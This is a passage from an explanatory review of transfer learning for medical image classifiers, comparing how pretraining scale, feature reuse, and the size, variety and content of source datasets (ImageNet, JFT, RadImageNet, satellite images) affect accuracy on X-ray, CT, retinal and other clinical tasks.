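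The researchers also tested whether the fine-tuned models ended up in the same "basin". If every possible setting of the weights is a place on a map, with the loss as its height, training moves downhill and a basin is a wide valley where the loss stays low. The researchers blended the weights of two models, (1 − t)·A + t·B for t from 0 to 1, and tested each blend. Blends of two fine-tuned models worked about as well as the originals, both on X-rays and on the other images. Blends of two models trained from scratch did much worse, even when both had started from the same random weights.

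That last detail shows that a shared starting point is not enough to keep two models in one basin. Pretraining moves the network to a region of weight space that fine-tuning usually does not leave. We can't conclude that features make this region useful, because the researchers did not run the blending test on weights with only the pretrained scale. Fine-tuned models were also less distinctly close to each other on X-rays than elsewhere. The distance between the weights of two fine-tuned models was 200, against 255 for two trained from scratch. On clip art, the distances were 178 and 822.

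Fine-tuned models also had more mistakes in common than models trained from scratch did. A hospital that averages several models to reduce errors would therefore probably gain less if all of them started from the same pretrained weights.

### When scale is not enough

*Transfusion* studied only convolutional networks, mostly with large datasets. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) repeated the *Transfusion* scaling experiment with two convolutional networks and two transformers on five datasets. Each network started from ordinary random weights, random weights with the pretrained mean and variance, or the full pretrained weights. Each score in the table is the mean of five runs. The datasets and measures are the same as in the group's 2023 comparison, described earlier, but the runs are different. The distance from ImageNet is the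 Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images. A lower value means that the two sets are more alike.

| Target dataset | Images | Distance from ImageNet | DeiT-S (transformer) | ResNet-50 (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 25,333 | 141 | 0.576 → 0.607 → 0.824 | 0.664 → 0.635 → 0.795 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | 155 | 0.907 → 0.895 → 0.949 | 0.919 → 0.933 → 0.957 |
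| Retinal photographs | 3,662 | 160 | 0.684 → 0.721 → 0.894 | 0.845 → 0.848 → 0.888 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 181 | 0.740 → 0.734 → 0.792 | 0.796 → 0.794 → 0.800 |
| Lymph node tissue | 327,680 | 202 | 0.921 → 0.916 → 0.962 | 0.948 → 0.959 → 0.960 |

Starting from the full pretrained weights beat keeping only their scale in all 20 combinations of network and dataset. Keeping only the scale beat ordinary random weights in only 10 of the 20. For the DeiT-S transformer, keeping the scale recovered at most about a fifth of the gain from pretraining, and on three datasets it made the model slightly worse. This is strong evidence that transformers depend on the learned features.

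Matsoukas and colleagues regard *Transfusion* as a special case, in which convolutional networks gain little from pretraining because they are fine-tuned on large datasets unlike ImageNet, and most of that gain comes from the scale of the pretrained weights. Their own scores support the claim about scale in only one of the four relevant cases, ResNet-50 on lymph node tissue, where scale accounts for 0.011 of the 0.012 gain. On chest X-rays, both convolutional networks did slightly worse with the pretrained scale than with ordinary random weights.

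The two studies also disagree about ResNet-50 on retinal photographs. In *Transfusion*, which used 10,000 images, matching the scale of the pretrained weights recovered almost three quarters of the gain from pretraining. Matsoukas and colleagues used fewer than 4,000 images, and the same step recovered only 0.003 of a 0.043 gain. The measures also differed, since *Transfusion* scored only the detection of referable disease, while Matsoukas and colleagues scored agreement with all five grades. The ordinary random weights used for comparison may matter as well, because Matsoukas and colleagues set them with Kaiming initialisation, a formula that already gives each layer a sensible scale and so leaves less room for improvement.

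They conclude that pretraining helps more, and feature reuse matters more, when the dataset is small and close to ImageNet. The effect of distance from ImageNet is less certain than that of architecture, because the three closest datasets are also the three smallest. The effects of distance and size cannot be separated with only five datasets and three different measures of accuracy.

In the transplants, DeiT-S gained most of its accuracy from the first few pretrained blocks. In another test, its first five blocks alone performed about as well as all twelve. ResNet-50 gained a little from each additional group of pretrained layers on the small datasets and almost nothing from any of them on the large ones. Matsoukas and colleagues link the difference to attention, which a transformer uses to relate patches of an image. With pretrained weights, the early blocks of DeiT-S related some patches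 to their neighbours and others to distant parts of the image. With the pretrained scale alone, they attended mainly to distant patches, and the clinical datasets were too small for them to learn the local pattern that a convolutional network has from the start.

Matsoukas and colleagues also took each fine-tuned model, reset one layer at a time to its starting values, and measured the loss in accuracy. This is more informative than a similarity score because it shows whether the changes to a layer mattered. Models that started from pretrained weights had few layers where a reset greatly reduced accuracy, and fewer than models that started from random weights matching only the scale of the pretrained ones. The difference was smallest for ResNet-50 on chest X-rays and lymph node tissue, where pretraining helped it least.

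### Do self-supervised transformers keep their features?

Similarity scores from newer models are further evidence against equating small changes with reuse. *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation* (Zu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three transformers of similar size, each fine-tuned on five medical datasets. One was pretrained on ImageNet labels, one (OpenCLIP) on images with captions and one (DINOv2) on images alone. Skin images gave the lowest similarity of the five datasets, with CKA similarity to the pretrained model generally ending below 0.45. Pretraining still helped in most cases. On retinal photographs, the model pretrained on labels reached 83.9% accuracy, compared with 72.7% when trained from scratch.

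In Zu and colleagues' chest X-ray experiments with 2,140 training images, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 had a mean average precision of about 12, against 13.6 for training from scratch. This contradicts their statement that training from scratch was consistently worse, and may be a case of negative transfer. A likely cause is the learning rate, which was six times the one Matsoukas and colleagues used for pretrained models and may have damaged the pretrained features.

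In *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks*, Jiang and Veeraraghavan (2026) controlled the source data more tightly. They pretrained the same kind of transformer on 10,412 CT scans with each of nine self-supervised methods, then fine-tuned it to outline organs and tumours. The most accurate method, SMIT, combines filling in hidden parts of a scan with matching a teacher network. On new CT scans, its low and middle layers changed little and its top layers changed a lot, as expected if the model reuses pretrained features.

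On MRI scans, every model changed substantially in all layers, but pretraining with SMIT still raised the Dice score for lung tumours from 0.625 to 0.79. This was a larger gain than on CT, where the score rose from 0.61 to 0.725. The MRI test set had only 17 scans, though, and SMIT's layers changed somewhat less with the full training set than with five or ten scans. Conversely, a model pretrained by contrastive learning stayed relatively close to its starting state in every layer when trained on five MRI scans, but it was much less accurate than when trained on 20.

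Ergün, Chandarana and colleagues (2026), in *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI*, found a similar mismatch. Their transformers changed more when learning to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from healthy ageing than when learning to recognise mild cognitive impairment. They also did better on the Alzheimer's task, with a best AUC of 0.945 against 0.780 for mild cognitive impairment. The model that kept most of its pretrained structure on the Alzheimer's task reached only 0.835. Ergün and colleagues caution that CKA measures how much a model has adapted but cannot show why.

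A layer can change a lot during fine-tuning and still have benefited from its starting features. For example, an edge detector tuned to CT may need adjusting for the different contrast of MRI. Experiments that copy weights avoid this ambiguity. *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (2026) copied weights from one pretrained network into vision transformers with a different form of attention that needs less compute. Copying the layers that process each patch separately preserved most of the benefit of pretraining, but copying the attention weights could make the model worse than using random ones. A pretrained weight is evidently useful only if the calculation around it stays the same, which scaling alone would not explain.

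### How scale affects feature reuse

The two explanations are compatible, because the scale of the weights can determine whether a network reuses its features at all. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues proved this for a very simple network in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026). The network multiplies each input feature by a weight in an early layer and then by another in the output layer, and adds up the results. The product of the two weights is the feature's coefficient, its overall influence on the answer.

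When there are fewer training examples than features, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Training picks the set with the lowest total penalty. For a small coefficient z, the penalty is about z²/(2√k), where

√k = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β/c)²)) + γ².

Here β is the feature's coefficient after pretraining, c is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining, and γ is the scale of the new output layer at the start of fine-tuning. The value of λ ranges from −1, when all the initial scale is in the output layer, to 1, when it is all in the early layer. A larger k makes a feature easier for the model to use.

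With c = 0.01, λ = 0 and γ = 0, a feature used in pretraining (β = 1) has √k ≈ 2.02, while an unused one (β = 0) has √k = 0.04. The same small coefficient therefore incurs a penalty about 50 times lower on the used feature, so fine-tuning strongly favours reuse. If the new output layer starts with large weights, say γ = 3, the values become 11.02 and 9.04. The penalties then differ by a factor of only about 1.2, and pretraining hardly influences the result.

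Moving λ towards −1 gives the early layer smaller weights before pretraining. With γ = 0, familiar features keep their 50-fold advantage, but k becomes smaller for all of them, which pushes the network towards solutions that use only a few features. Anguita and colleagues found that this works best when the target task needs some but not all of the pretrained features, because the network can reuse them and refine its selection. They also found that the same scales affected the accuracy of ResNets on small photographs and house numbers, and of transformers on arithmetic problems. They did not test medical images.

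## How much do the size and variety of the pretraining set matter?

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the features a network learns in pretraining, so the choice of source dataset should matter. A larger dataset lets the network learn features more precisely, and a more varied one gives it more kinds of feature to learn. Experiments support both effects, within limits. Increasing the source dataset from about a million photographs to 14 million or more has improved performance on clinical tasks by at most about 5.5 points (counting 0.01 of AUC as a point), and sometimes not at all. Variety helps mainly when it covers something the target task needs.

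### A theoretical limit on the error

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, analysed a model with two parts. A shared representation turns each image into features, and a separate final function turns the features into an answer for each task. The model learns its representation from several labelled source tasks. It then freezes the representation and learns only a new final function for the target task. The transfer risk is the model's expected loss on new target images, minus the loss it would have with the true representation and final function. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the risk is at most

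(1/ν) · √[(C(H) + t·C(F)) / (n·t)] + √[C(F) / m].

Here t is the number of source tasks, n is the number of labelled images per source task, and m is the number of labelled target images. C(H) is the complexity of the representation, roughly how much there is to learn about it, and C(F) is the complexity of a final function. The term before the plus sign is the source error, which comes from imperfect features, and the term after it is the target error, which comes from having few target labels.

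The remaining symbol, ν, is the diversity of the source tasks. A small error in the learned representation adds some loss to the source tasks on average, and it could add more to a particular target task. The source tasks have diversity ν if the added loss on any target task is at most 1/ν times the average added loss on the source tasks, plus a small allowance. If no source task uses a certain feature, the model can miss that feature without any penalty in pretraining. Then ν is zero, and the bound gives no guarantee for a target task that needs the feature.

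For logistic regression on d pixel values with r features, the bound becomes

(1/ν) · (√[d·r² / (n·t)] + √[r / n]) + √[r / m].

This example uses images of 10,000 pixels with two features, such as texture and colour. Each of the 100 source tasks depends on only one feature. In this simple case, ν is the share of tasks that use the rarer feature. Every constant is set to 1, so only comparisons between the rows below are meaningful.

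| Tasks using texture / colour | Images per source task | Target labels | Source error | Target error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 100,000 | 200 | 0.135 | 0.100 | 0.235 |
| 50 / 50 | 100,000 | 800 | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.185 |
| 50 / 50 | 400,000 | 200 | 0.068 | 0.100 | 0.168 |
| 90 / 10 | 100,000 | 200 | 0.677 | 0.100 | 0.777 |
| 90 / 10 | 100,000 | 800 | 0.677 | 0.050 | 0.727 |
| 90 / 10 | 2,500,000 | 200 | 0.135 | 0.100 | 0.235 |

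When only 10 of the 100 tasks use colour, the source error is five times as large, and bringing it back down takes 25 times as many source images. Extra target labels barely help, because they don't improve the features. Without transfer, the corresponding bound is √(d/m), and the hospital would need about 180,000 target labels to reach 0.235.

Clinical data violate several of this result's assumptions. The theory requires all tasks to draw their images from the same distribution, so the bound has no term for the difference between photographs and X-rays, or between two hospitals. It also requires independent examples, but neighbouring CT slices from one patient are correlated. The representation stays frozen, as in a linear probe, and Tripuraneni and colleagues left fine-tuning to future work. They also define diversity in terms of labelled tasks, so their definition doesn't apply directly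 to self-supervised learning. The formula is still a useful guide to what might happen. In it, more source images cannot replace target labels, and many more are needed to make up for missing variety.

### From 1.3 million to 300 million photographs

The largest early test on clinical images was a Google study, *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (Mustafa, Loh and colleagues, 2021). It compared networks pretrained with labels on ImageNet (1.3 million images), ImageNet-21k (14 million) and JFT-300M (300 million). The networks were Big Transfer (BiT) ResNets, which use different normalisation layers from standard ResNets, and they ranged from 24 million to 380 million weights. The baseline was a standard ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

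The researchers fine-tuned each network on three tasks: predicting breast cancer within 39 months from British mammograms, recognising five conditions on CheXpert X-rays, and choosing among 27 skin diagnoses. They tuned the settings for each network on each task and repeated the training five or ten times. They tested out-of-distribution performance on American mammograms, X-rays from another American hospital (the NIH collection), and photographs from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table gives the AUC for mammograms and X-rays and the accuracy for skin.

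| Network and source | UK mammograms | US mammograms | CheXpert X-rays | NIH X-rays | Skin, original source | Skin, new clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, ImageNet | 0.859 | 0.730 | 0.762 | 0.750 | 58.7% | 22.3% |
| Small BiT, ImageNet | 0.866 | 0.718 | 0.765 | 0.728 | 59.3% | 23.6% |
| Small BiT, ImageNet-21k | 0.868 | 0.725 | 0.768 | 0.747 | 61.9% | 25.7% |
| Small BiT, JFT | 0.867 | 0.732 | 0.766 | 0.755 | 61.9% | 26.0% |
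| Large BiT, ImageNet | 0.868 | 0.739 | 0.769 | 0.756 | 62.0% | 27.7% |
| Large BiT, ImageNet-21k | 0.871 | 0.741 | 0.772 | 0.764 | 64.0% | 26.8% |
| Large BiT, JFT | 0.871 | 0.745 | 0.774 | 0.769 | 64.0% | 28.6% |

The large network pretrained on JFT was the best or joint best on every test. In distribution, it beat the baseline by 1.2 points on mammograms, 1.2 on X-rays and 5.3 on skin photographs. Out of distribution, it beat the baseline by 1.5, 1.9 and 6.3 points. But it was right about only 28.6% of the skin cases from the new clinics, where cancers were far more common than in the training data.

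The larger source dataset, JFT, accounted for most of the out-of-distribution gain on X-rays, but not on mammograms or skin images. Pretraining the same large network on JFT instead of ImageNet added 0.6 of the 1.5 points gained on mammograms, 1.3 of the 1.9 on X-rays and 0.9 of the 6.3 on skin images. The rest came from the bigger network and its modified layers.

These shares depend on the network. JFT raised the small BiT network's scores more, by 1.4, 2.7 and 2.4 points. On mammograms and X-rays, however, most of this gain only brought the network level with the baseline, an ordinary ResNet-50. With ImageNet weights it had scored 1.2 and 2.2 points below that baseline, and with JFT weights it scored 0.2 and 0.5 points above it.

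Increasing the pretraining set from 14 million images (ImageNet-21k) to 300 million (JFT) made almost no difference on in-distribution tests, where the two large networks never differed by more than 0.2 points. On out-of-distribution tests, the JFT network scored 0.4 to 1.8 points higher. JFT's automatic labels are often wrong, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of images. The small in-distribution difference helps most teams, because only the ImageNet-21k weights are public.

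The large BiT network also needed fewer target labels. It matched the baseline with 62% of the training data for mammograms, 41% for X-rays and 30% for skin images. The larger networks needed fewer labels because they started from a higher score. All the networks lost about the same proportion of their performance when Mustafa and colleagues reduced the data.

Mustafa and colleagues also looked at which layers changed during fine-tuning. In the large skin models, the deeper layers stayed more similar to their starting state after pretraining on ImageNet-21k or JFT than after pretraining on ImageNet. In the mammography models, larger pretraining datasets led to larger weight changes in the early layers and smaller ones in the later layers. They suggest that pretraining at this scale produces high-level features that clinical tasks can reuse. This is plausible, but a layer can stay the same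 without being useful, as the randomly initialised first layers did in *Transfusion*.

### Larger gains on chest X-rays

In *Effect of Pre-Training Scale*, Cherti and Jitsev (2021) found a stronger effect of size. They pretrained two ResNets, with 26 million and 928 million weights, on either ImageNet or the larger ImageNet-21k. They also pretrained both networks on either one collection of chest X-rays or a combination of three or four, with up to 873,000 images. Each cell below gives the score after pretraining on the smaller source, then on the larger one. Scores are AUC for the four large target datasets and accuracy for the two small ones.

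| Target X-rays | Photographs, small network | Photographs, large network | X-rays, small network | X-rays, large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (112,000) | 0.755 → 0.810 | 0.798 → 0.828 | 0.701 → 0.742 | 0.780 → 0.790 |
| PadChest (160,000) | 0.767 → 0.810 | 0.796 → 0.839 | 0.681 → 0.681 | 0.759 → 0.752 |
| CheXpert (224,000) | 0.848 → 0.866 | 0.868 → 0.878 | 0.821 → 0.867 | 0.849 → 0.878 |
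| MIMIC-CXR (377,000) | 0.854 → 0.868 | 0.869 → 0.878 | 0.842 → 0.864 | 0.876 → 0.880 |
| COVIDx (16,000) | 76.3% → 78.4% | 78.1% → 78.9% | 68.5% → 76.1% | 78.7% → 83.0% |
| Tuberculosis (800) | 79.8% → 83.5% | 81.5% → 80.8% | 79.8% → 81.7% | 79.0% → 90.9% |

Pretraining on ten times as many photographs improved every result on the four large targets, by 0.9 to 5.5 points. On the two small targets, only the small network clearly improved.

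For CheXpert, the gains of 1.8 and 1.0 points are several times the 0.3 that Mustafa and colleagues found for the same change of source. One possible reason is that Mustafa and colleagues searched for good settings for every network, whereas Cherti and Jitsev used a fixed rule designed for photographs, which may have suited some starting weights better than others. Cherti and Jitsev acknowledge that tuning each network separately could change the effect of scale.

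More X-rays usually helped as well, except on PadChest. Cherti and Jitsev pretrained only on the diagnoses shared by all the combined collections, so adding a collection could increase the number of images but reduce the number of labels. On PadChest, the small network's score rose from 0.681 to 0.701 when a second collection was added, then fell back to 0.681 with a third. The loss of labels may explain this, but Cherti and Jitsev did not test that explanation.

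With only a few labelled X-rays per class, larger source datasets gave no consistent benefit. One possible reason is that, in the bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues, the target error dominates when labels are very scarce, and better features cannot reduce it. The results also varied so much between runs that a small benefit would have been hard to detect.

### Changing only the number of images

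ImageNet-21k has more images and more classes than ImageNet, and a combination of X-ray collections covers more hospitals than a single collection, so these comparisons change size and variety together. Random subsets of one collection test the effect of size better, because they keep roughly the same mixture of images.

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, ran such a test on wildlife photographs. They fine-tuned many networks on about 130,000 images from automatic cameras, then tested them on images from the same cameras and from new ones. Switching to new cameras resembles moving a clinical model to a new scanner. They measured effective robustness, which is how a model's score on the new cameras compares with the score predicted from its performance on the familiar ones. If two models both score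 0.50 on familiar cameras, but one scores 0.35 and the other 0.40 on new cameras, the second has higher effective robustness.

Pretraining on 5,000 ImageNet photographs made the models no more robust than training from scratch. Pretraining on 25,000, about a fifth of the number used for fine-tuning, made them much more robust, and larger subsets helped further. The benefit seems to level off around the size of ImageNet. CLIP models, which learn from images with captions, were no more robust than ImageNet models despite training on 15 million to 400 million images.

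Research on accuracy also suggests that more pretraining data brings only small gains at the scale of a million images. According to *How Does the Spatial Distribution of Pre-training Data Affect Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2025), Cole and colleagues found in 2022 that halving a pretraining set of a million images reduced performance by only about 1–2%.

Medical collections are often small enough that extra images matter. McConnell, Vasudev and colleagues (2025), in *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection*, pretrained a model called TANGERINE on 10%, 40% and 100% of about 98,000 low-dose chest CT scans. Performance tended to fall with less pretraining data, including on hospitals whose scans were not used in pretraining or fine-tuning. *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography* (2025) reports a similar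 pattern with 10%, 30% and 100% of its scans. On one external dataset, however, going from 10% to 30% changed little, and most of the gain came with the full collection.

Larger networks need more pretraining images. In *Towards Generalist Intelligence in Dentistry* (2025), larger transformers did better than smaller ones after pretraining on a large set of dental images, but could do worse after pretraining on only 10,000. The biggest network may therefore not be the best choice for a team pretraining its own model on a modest archive.

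Larger sources also usually mean longer training. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) used training sets of 30,000 to 3.5 million chest X-rays with reports. It kept the number of passes through the data fixed for its main model, so training took about 20 minutes on the smallest set and 41 hours on the largest. Any gain from the larger set could therefore come from new images, extra updates or both.

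### Changing variety at a fixed size

Ramanujan and colleagues also varied the contents of the source while keeping its size constant. With 60,000 images in total, it made no difference to robustness whether they used more classes or more images per class. When they trained on broad classes, such as "dog", it also made no difference whether the images in each came from 4, 8 or 12 narrower classes. Nor did it matter whether the source contained only animals or only objects, even though the target task was to identify animals.

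Merging ImageNet's 1,000 label classes into 232 reduced robustness slightly, and merging them into five reduced it much more, but even pretraining with five classes was better than training from scratch. Pretraining on computer-generated fractals helped less than pretraining on the same number of photographs.

These results are compatible with the theoretical bound, even though diversity matters in the bound. Even a reduced selection of ImageNet contains many shapes, textures and backgrounds, and may already cover every feature that the wildlife task needs. Adding variety would then increase ν very little. Ramanujan and colleagues similarly suggest that robustness stops improving once a source is diverse enough.

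Clinical collections can be much narrower, and in one CT study more variety improved results on some tasks even though the number of scans was similar. McConnell and colleagues pretrained one model on a mixed 10% sample of their CT collection and another on scans from a single British screening study, SUMMIT. The full collection also included 27 public datasets from eight countries. The mixed model was better at detecting lung cancer in an external dataset and at recognising bronchiectasis, a widening of the airways, in SUMMIT scans. The two models did about equally well on most of the other tasks that used unfamiliar datasets.

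Images from a single place can produce broadly useful features. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models pretrained by the same methods on 904,170 retinal photographs each. One set came from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where the patients were ethnically diverse and had an average age of 69. The other came from a community screening programme in Shanghai, whose participants were all Chinese and had an average age of 47. The cameras and the rates of disease also differed.

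The two models performed similarly on most tasks. On the Shanghai data, they did not differ significantly in any comparison. On the Moorfields data, the Moorfields model was significantly better in 3 of 12 comparisons, all involving stroke prediction. On public datasets from several countries, the models performed comparably in 18 of 24 comparisons, and neither was consistently better in the rest.

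The averages hid a large difference by age. When Zhou and colleagues tested linear probes for diabetic retinopathy on Moorfields patients, the Shanghai model's AUC was 0.073 higher than the Moorfields model's for people under 40 and 0.047 lower for people over 70. People under 40 made up 28% of the Shanghai pretraining set but only 1.5% of the Moorfields set. For people over 70, the shares were 4% and 52%. The gap narrowed after they added synthetic images of the underrepresented age groups. They found no such pattern for sex or ethnicity, although only one of the pretraining sets was ethnically diverse. A developer choosing which images to add would therefore do better to focus on underrepresented patient groups whose images look different, rather than increase variety in general.

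A small pretraining set can work better than a much larger one. *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024) compared pretraining on 546 breast images with pretraining on 13,932 images of abdominal organs. The breast images gave better results on seven of nine other datasets. The study attributes this partly to variety, but the two sets also differ in content and task. On two closely related organ datasets, the AUCs from the two pretraining sets differed by at most 0.003.

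More varied pretraining data may help only when they closely resemble the target data. *How Does the Spatial Distribution of Pre-training Data Affect Geospatial Foundation Models?* cites Hammoud and colleagues, who found this for self-supervised image models. In the wildlife experiment, by contrast, pretraining on images of animals was no better than pretraining on images of objects, but that experiment measured robustness in models pretrained with labels.

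### Wildlife and satellite images

Two comparisons of pretrained models show that the content of a pretraining dataset can matter more than its size. In *A Systematic Benchmarking Analysis of Transfer Learning for Medical Image Analysis*, Hosseinzadeh Taher, Haghighi and colleagues (2021) compared ImageNet with iNat2021, a collection of 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species. iNat2021 has twice as many images as ImageNet and finer distinctions between classes, but a narrower visual range. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on each dataset and fine-tuned it ten times on seven medical tasks.

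iNat2021 was better on all three segmentation tasks and worse on all four classification tasks. Hosseinzadeh Taher and colleagues concluded that fine-grained classes teach a network the local detail it needs to draw outlines. The segmentation gains were only 0.06 to 0.50 Dice points, though, and the variation between runs was large enough to account for them. The classification losses are more convincing. iNat2021 lowered the AUC by 0.8 points on CheXpert, 0.7 on tuberculosis and 0.3 on blood clots in the lungs, while a fourth task showed almost no difference. Doubling the number of photographs did not make up for their narrower range.

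Pretraining on the full iNat2021 dataset instead of a version one-fifth the size made almost no difference to segmentation. Models pretrained on the smaller version, which has 500,000 photographs of the same 10,000 species, scored within 0.2 Dice points of those pretrained on the full version on every segmentation task.

In *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models* (August 2026), Budimir, Gong and colleagues compared two DINOv3 transformers of the same size on eye images. One was pretrained on 1.7 billion web images and the other on 493 million satellite images. They reasoned that rivers and roads look like blood vessels, and that satellite images raise fewer privacy problems than medical ones. They froze both models and trained only a small output module for each task. The table gives Dice scores from 0 to 100, except in the last row, which gives accuracy.

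| Task | Test images | Web images | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding, ultra-widefield photographs | About 65 | 37.3 | 42.5 |
| Vessels, ultra-widefield photographs | 4 or 5 | 46.4 | 47.9 |
| Vessels, standard photographs | 200 | 60.6 | 60.5 |
| Capillaries, high-resolution microscope-like scans | 14 | 56.1 | 60.2 |
| Nerve fibre layer, OCT | 980 | 85.3 | 87.6 |
| Grade of macular oedema, OCT | 562 | 86.2% | 83.9% |

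The satellite model outperformed the web-image model in most of the comparisons despite being pretrained on less than a third as many images, so size cannot explain its advantage. It also graded diabetic retinopathy better on both standard and ultra-widefield photographs. The web-image model was better at grading macular oedema on OCT scans and at outlining three of five kinds of damage from macular degeneration.

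The resemblance between rivers and blood vessels explains only some of these results. The two models tied on the largest vessel test, while in OCT scans the satellite model was better on all eight layers of the retina, which form bands rather than branches. Budimir and colleagues suggest that the sharp boundaries and small scattered objects in satellite images may also have helped, but they did not test which property did. Several of the test sets were tiny, and full fine-tuning might reduce the differences. The segmentation module was too simple to recover vessels thinner than one of the transformer's patches, so a better module could change the ranking.

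## Are medical images better than photographs for pretraining?

Medical images seem the natural choice for pretraining for a clinical task if the content of a source dataset matters more than its size. A photograph usually shows a large object with a clear outline, whereas disease often appears as a slight change in local texture, such as a faint haze in one part of a lung. Pretraining on medical images teaches a network to respond to such changes, often in the same anatomy as the target images.

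Photograph datasets are larger than archives of scans and contain far more kinds of shape and texture. Fine-tuning can also make up for the differences between photographs and clinical images, because it adapts the learned features to the clinical images. Medical pretraining should therefore help mainly when the clinical dataset is too small, or the fine-tuning too limited, for the network to adapt.

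When the whole network is fine-tuned, ImageNet weights have matched or beaten medical ones in most comparisons on X-rays, retinal images and single CT or MRI slices. The clearest exceptions are recent models pretrained and tested on chest X-rays.

### The claim for RadImageNet

*RadImageNet* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known medical alternative to ImageNet. It contains 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images of 131,872 patients from a single outpatient centre. Many are "key images", which radiologists picked out and labelled during routine work because they showed a finding clearly. Another 263,039 come from normal examinations. The collection is about as large as ImageNet but has only 165 labels.

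The researchers trained four convolutional networks on it from scratch, ranging from DenseNet121 (about 8 million weights) to Inception-ResNet-v2 (about 56 million). They compared each with the same network pretrained on ImageNet, so both models in a pair were the same size. For each of eight target tasks, they averaged the results over 24 combinations of network, learning rate and number of frozen layers.

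| Target task | Images | Mean AUC, ImageNet | Gain with RadImageNet, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid nodules, ultrasound | 349 | 0.76 | 9.4 (2.6 to 16.2) |
| Breast masses, ultrasound | 780 | 0.90 | 4.0 (−0.6 to 8.7) |
| Knee ligament tears, MRI | 1,021 | 0.91 | 4.8 (1.7 to 8.8) |
| Meniscus tears, MRI | 4,201 | 0.92 | 4.5 (1.8 to 7.1) |
| COVID-19 or no COVID-19, CT | 9,050 | 0.76 | 6.1 (2.2 to 10.0) |
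| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 26,684 | 0.83 | 1.9 (−0.2 to 4.0) |
| COVID-19 or other pneumonia, CT | 58,766 | 0.95 | 1.7 (−1.4 to 4.7) |
| Bleeding in the head, CT | 573,614 | 0.91 | 0.9 (−1.7 to 3.4) |

RadImageNet was ahead on all eight tasks, usually by a wider margin on the smaller datasets. But four of the intervals include zero, which is hard to reconcile with the p-values below 0.001 that Mei and colleagues report for every task.

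The averaging matters more, because a hospital would use the best setting it could find. In 16 of the 24 settings, most or all of the pretrained network stayed frozen, yet Mei and colleagues found that fine-tuning every layer worked best. The ImageNet scores also varied more between settings, with a standard deviation of 0.14 on the thyroid task against 0.09 for RadImageNet. The table is therefore good evidence that RadImageNet features are more useful without adaptation and less sensitive to the settings, but weaker evidence that they lead to a better final model.

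Mei and colleagues also made heat maps of the pixels that most influenced each prediction and compared them with radiologists' outlines. The Dice score rose from 0.18 to 0.29 for thyroid nodules and from 0.14 to 0.16 for breast masses. The paper's summary reports the thyroid result as a 64.6% improvement, but an overlap of 0.29 is still poor.

### Why a replication reversed the ranking

A year later, Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina (2023), in *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging*, repeated part of the comparison and added new target datasets. They used only ResNet-50, so every model had about 25.6 million weights. They fine-tuned the pretrained models in two ways, either training all layers from the start or training the new last layer alone before training the whole network. For each source, the table gives the higher of the two mean AUCs.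 Models trained from scratch had only one training schedule.

| Target dataset | Images | From scratch | ImageNet | RadImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid ultrasound | 480 | 0.643 | 0.678 | 0.637 |
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | 0.852 | 0.951 | 0.910 |
| Mammograms | 3,568 | 0.683 | 0.773 | 0.743 |
| Knee MRI | 5,222 | 0.932 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| Children's chest X-rays | 5,856 | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.987 |
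| Lymph node tissue | 10,000 | 0.832 | 0.944 | 0.897 |
| Skin lesions | 10,015 | 0.958 | 0.976 | 0.962 |

Pretraining on ImageNet gave better results than pretraining on RadImageNet on six of the seven datasets. Two of those six contain skin and tissue images, which are unlike the images in RadImageNet. Of the five radiology datasets, ImageNet led by 3 to 4 points on three and was about level with RadImageNet on the other two. Results often varied between test folds by as much as these leads.

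The thyroid images show most clearly where the disagreement came from, because Juodelyte and colleagues also ran their network on the same 349 images that Mei and colleagues had used:

| Settings, on the same 349 images | ImageNet | RadImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Average over four networks and all settings (Mei and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, learning rate 0.0001, 30 passes | 0.817 | 0.854 |
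| ResNet-50, learning rate 0.00001, up to 200 passes | 0.876 | 0.859 |

Restricting the comparison to one fully fine-tuned network cut RadImageNet's lead from about 9 points to 3.7. Slower and longer training then raised the ImageNet model by 5.9 points and the RadImageNet model by 0.5, which put ImageNet ahead. Neither the 3.7-point lead nor ImageNet's later lead is larger than the variation between folds, so the thyroid data do not show which pretraining dataset is better. The choice of thyroid images had a much larger effect, as both models fell to between 0.62 and 0.65 when all 480 were used.

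The replication's settings may have favoured ImageNet. Juodelyte and colleagues used one low learning rate throughout and did not tune it, yet they recommend higher rates and more passes for RadImageNet than for ImageNet. They do not claim that ImageNet is the better source in general.

They also used canonical correlation analysis to compare the networks' internal features. The ImageNet and RadImageNet networks had different features in their middle layers and became even less alike after fine-tuning on the same images. In the first layer, the ImageNet filters resembled crisp edge detectors, while the RadImageNet filters were blurry.

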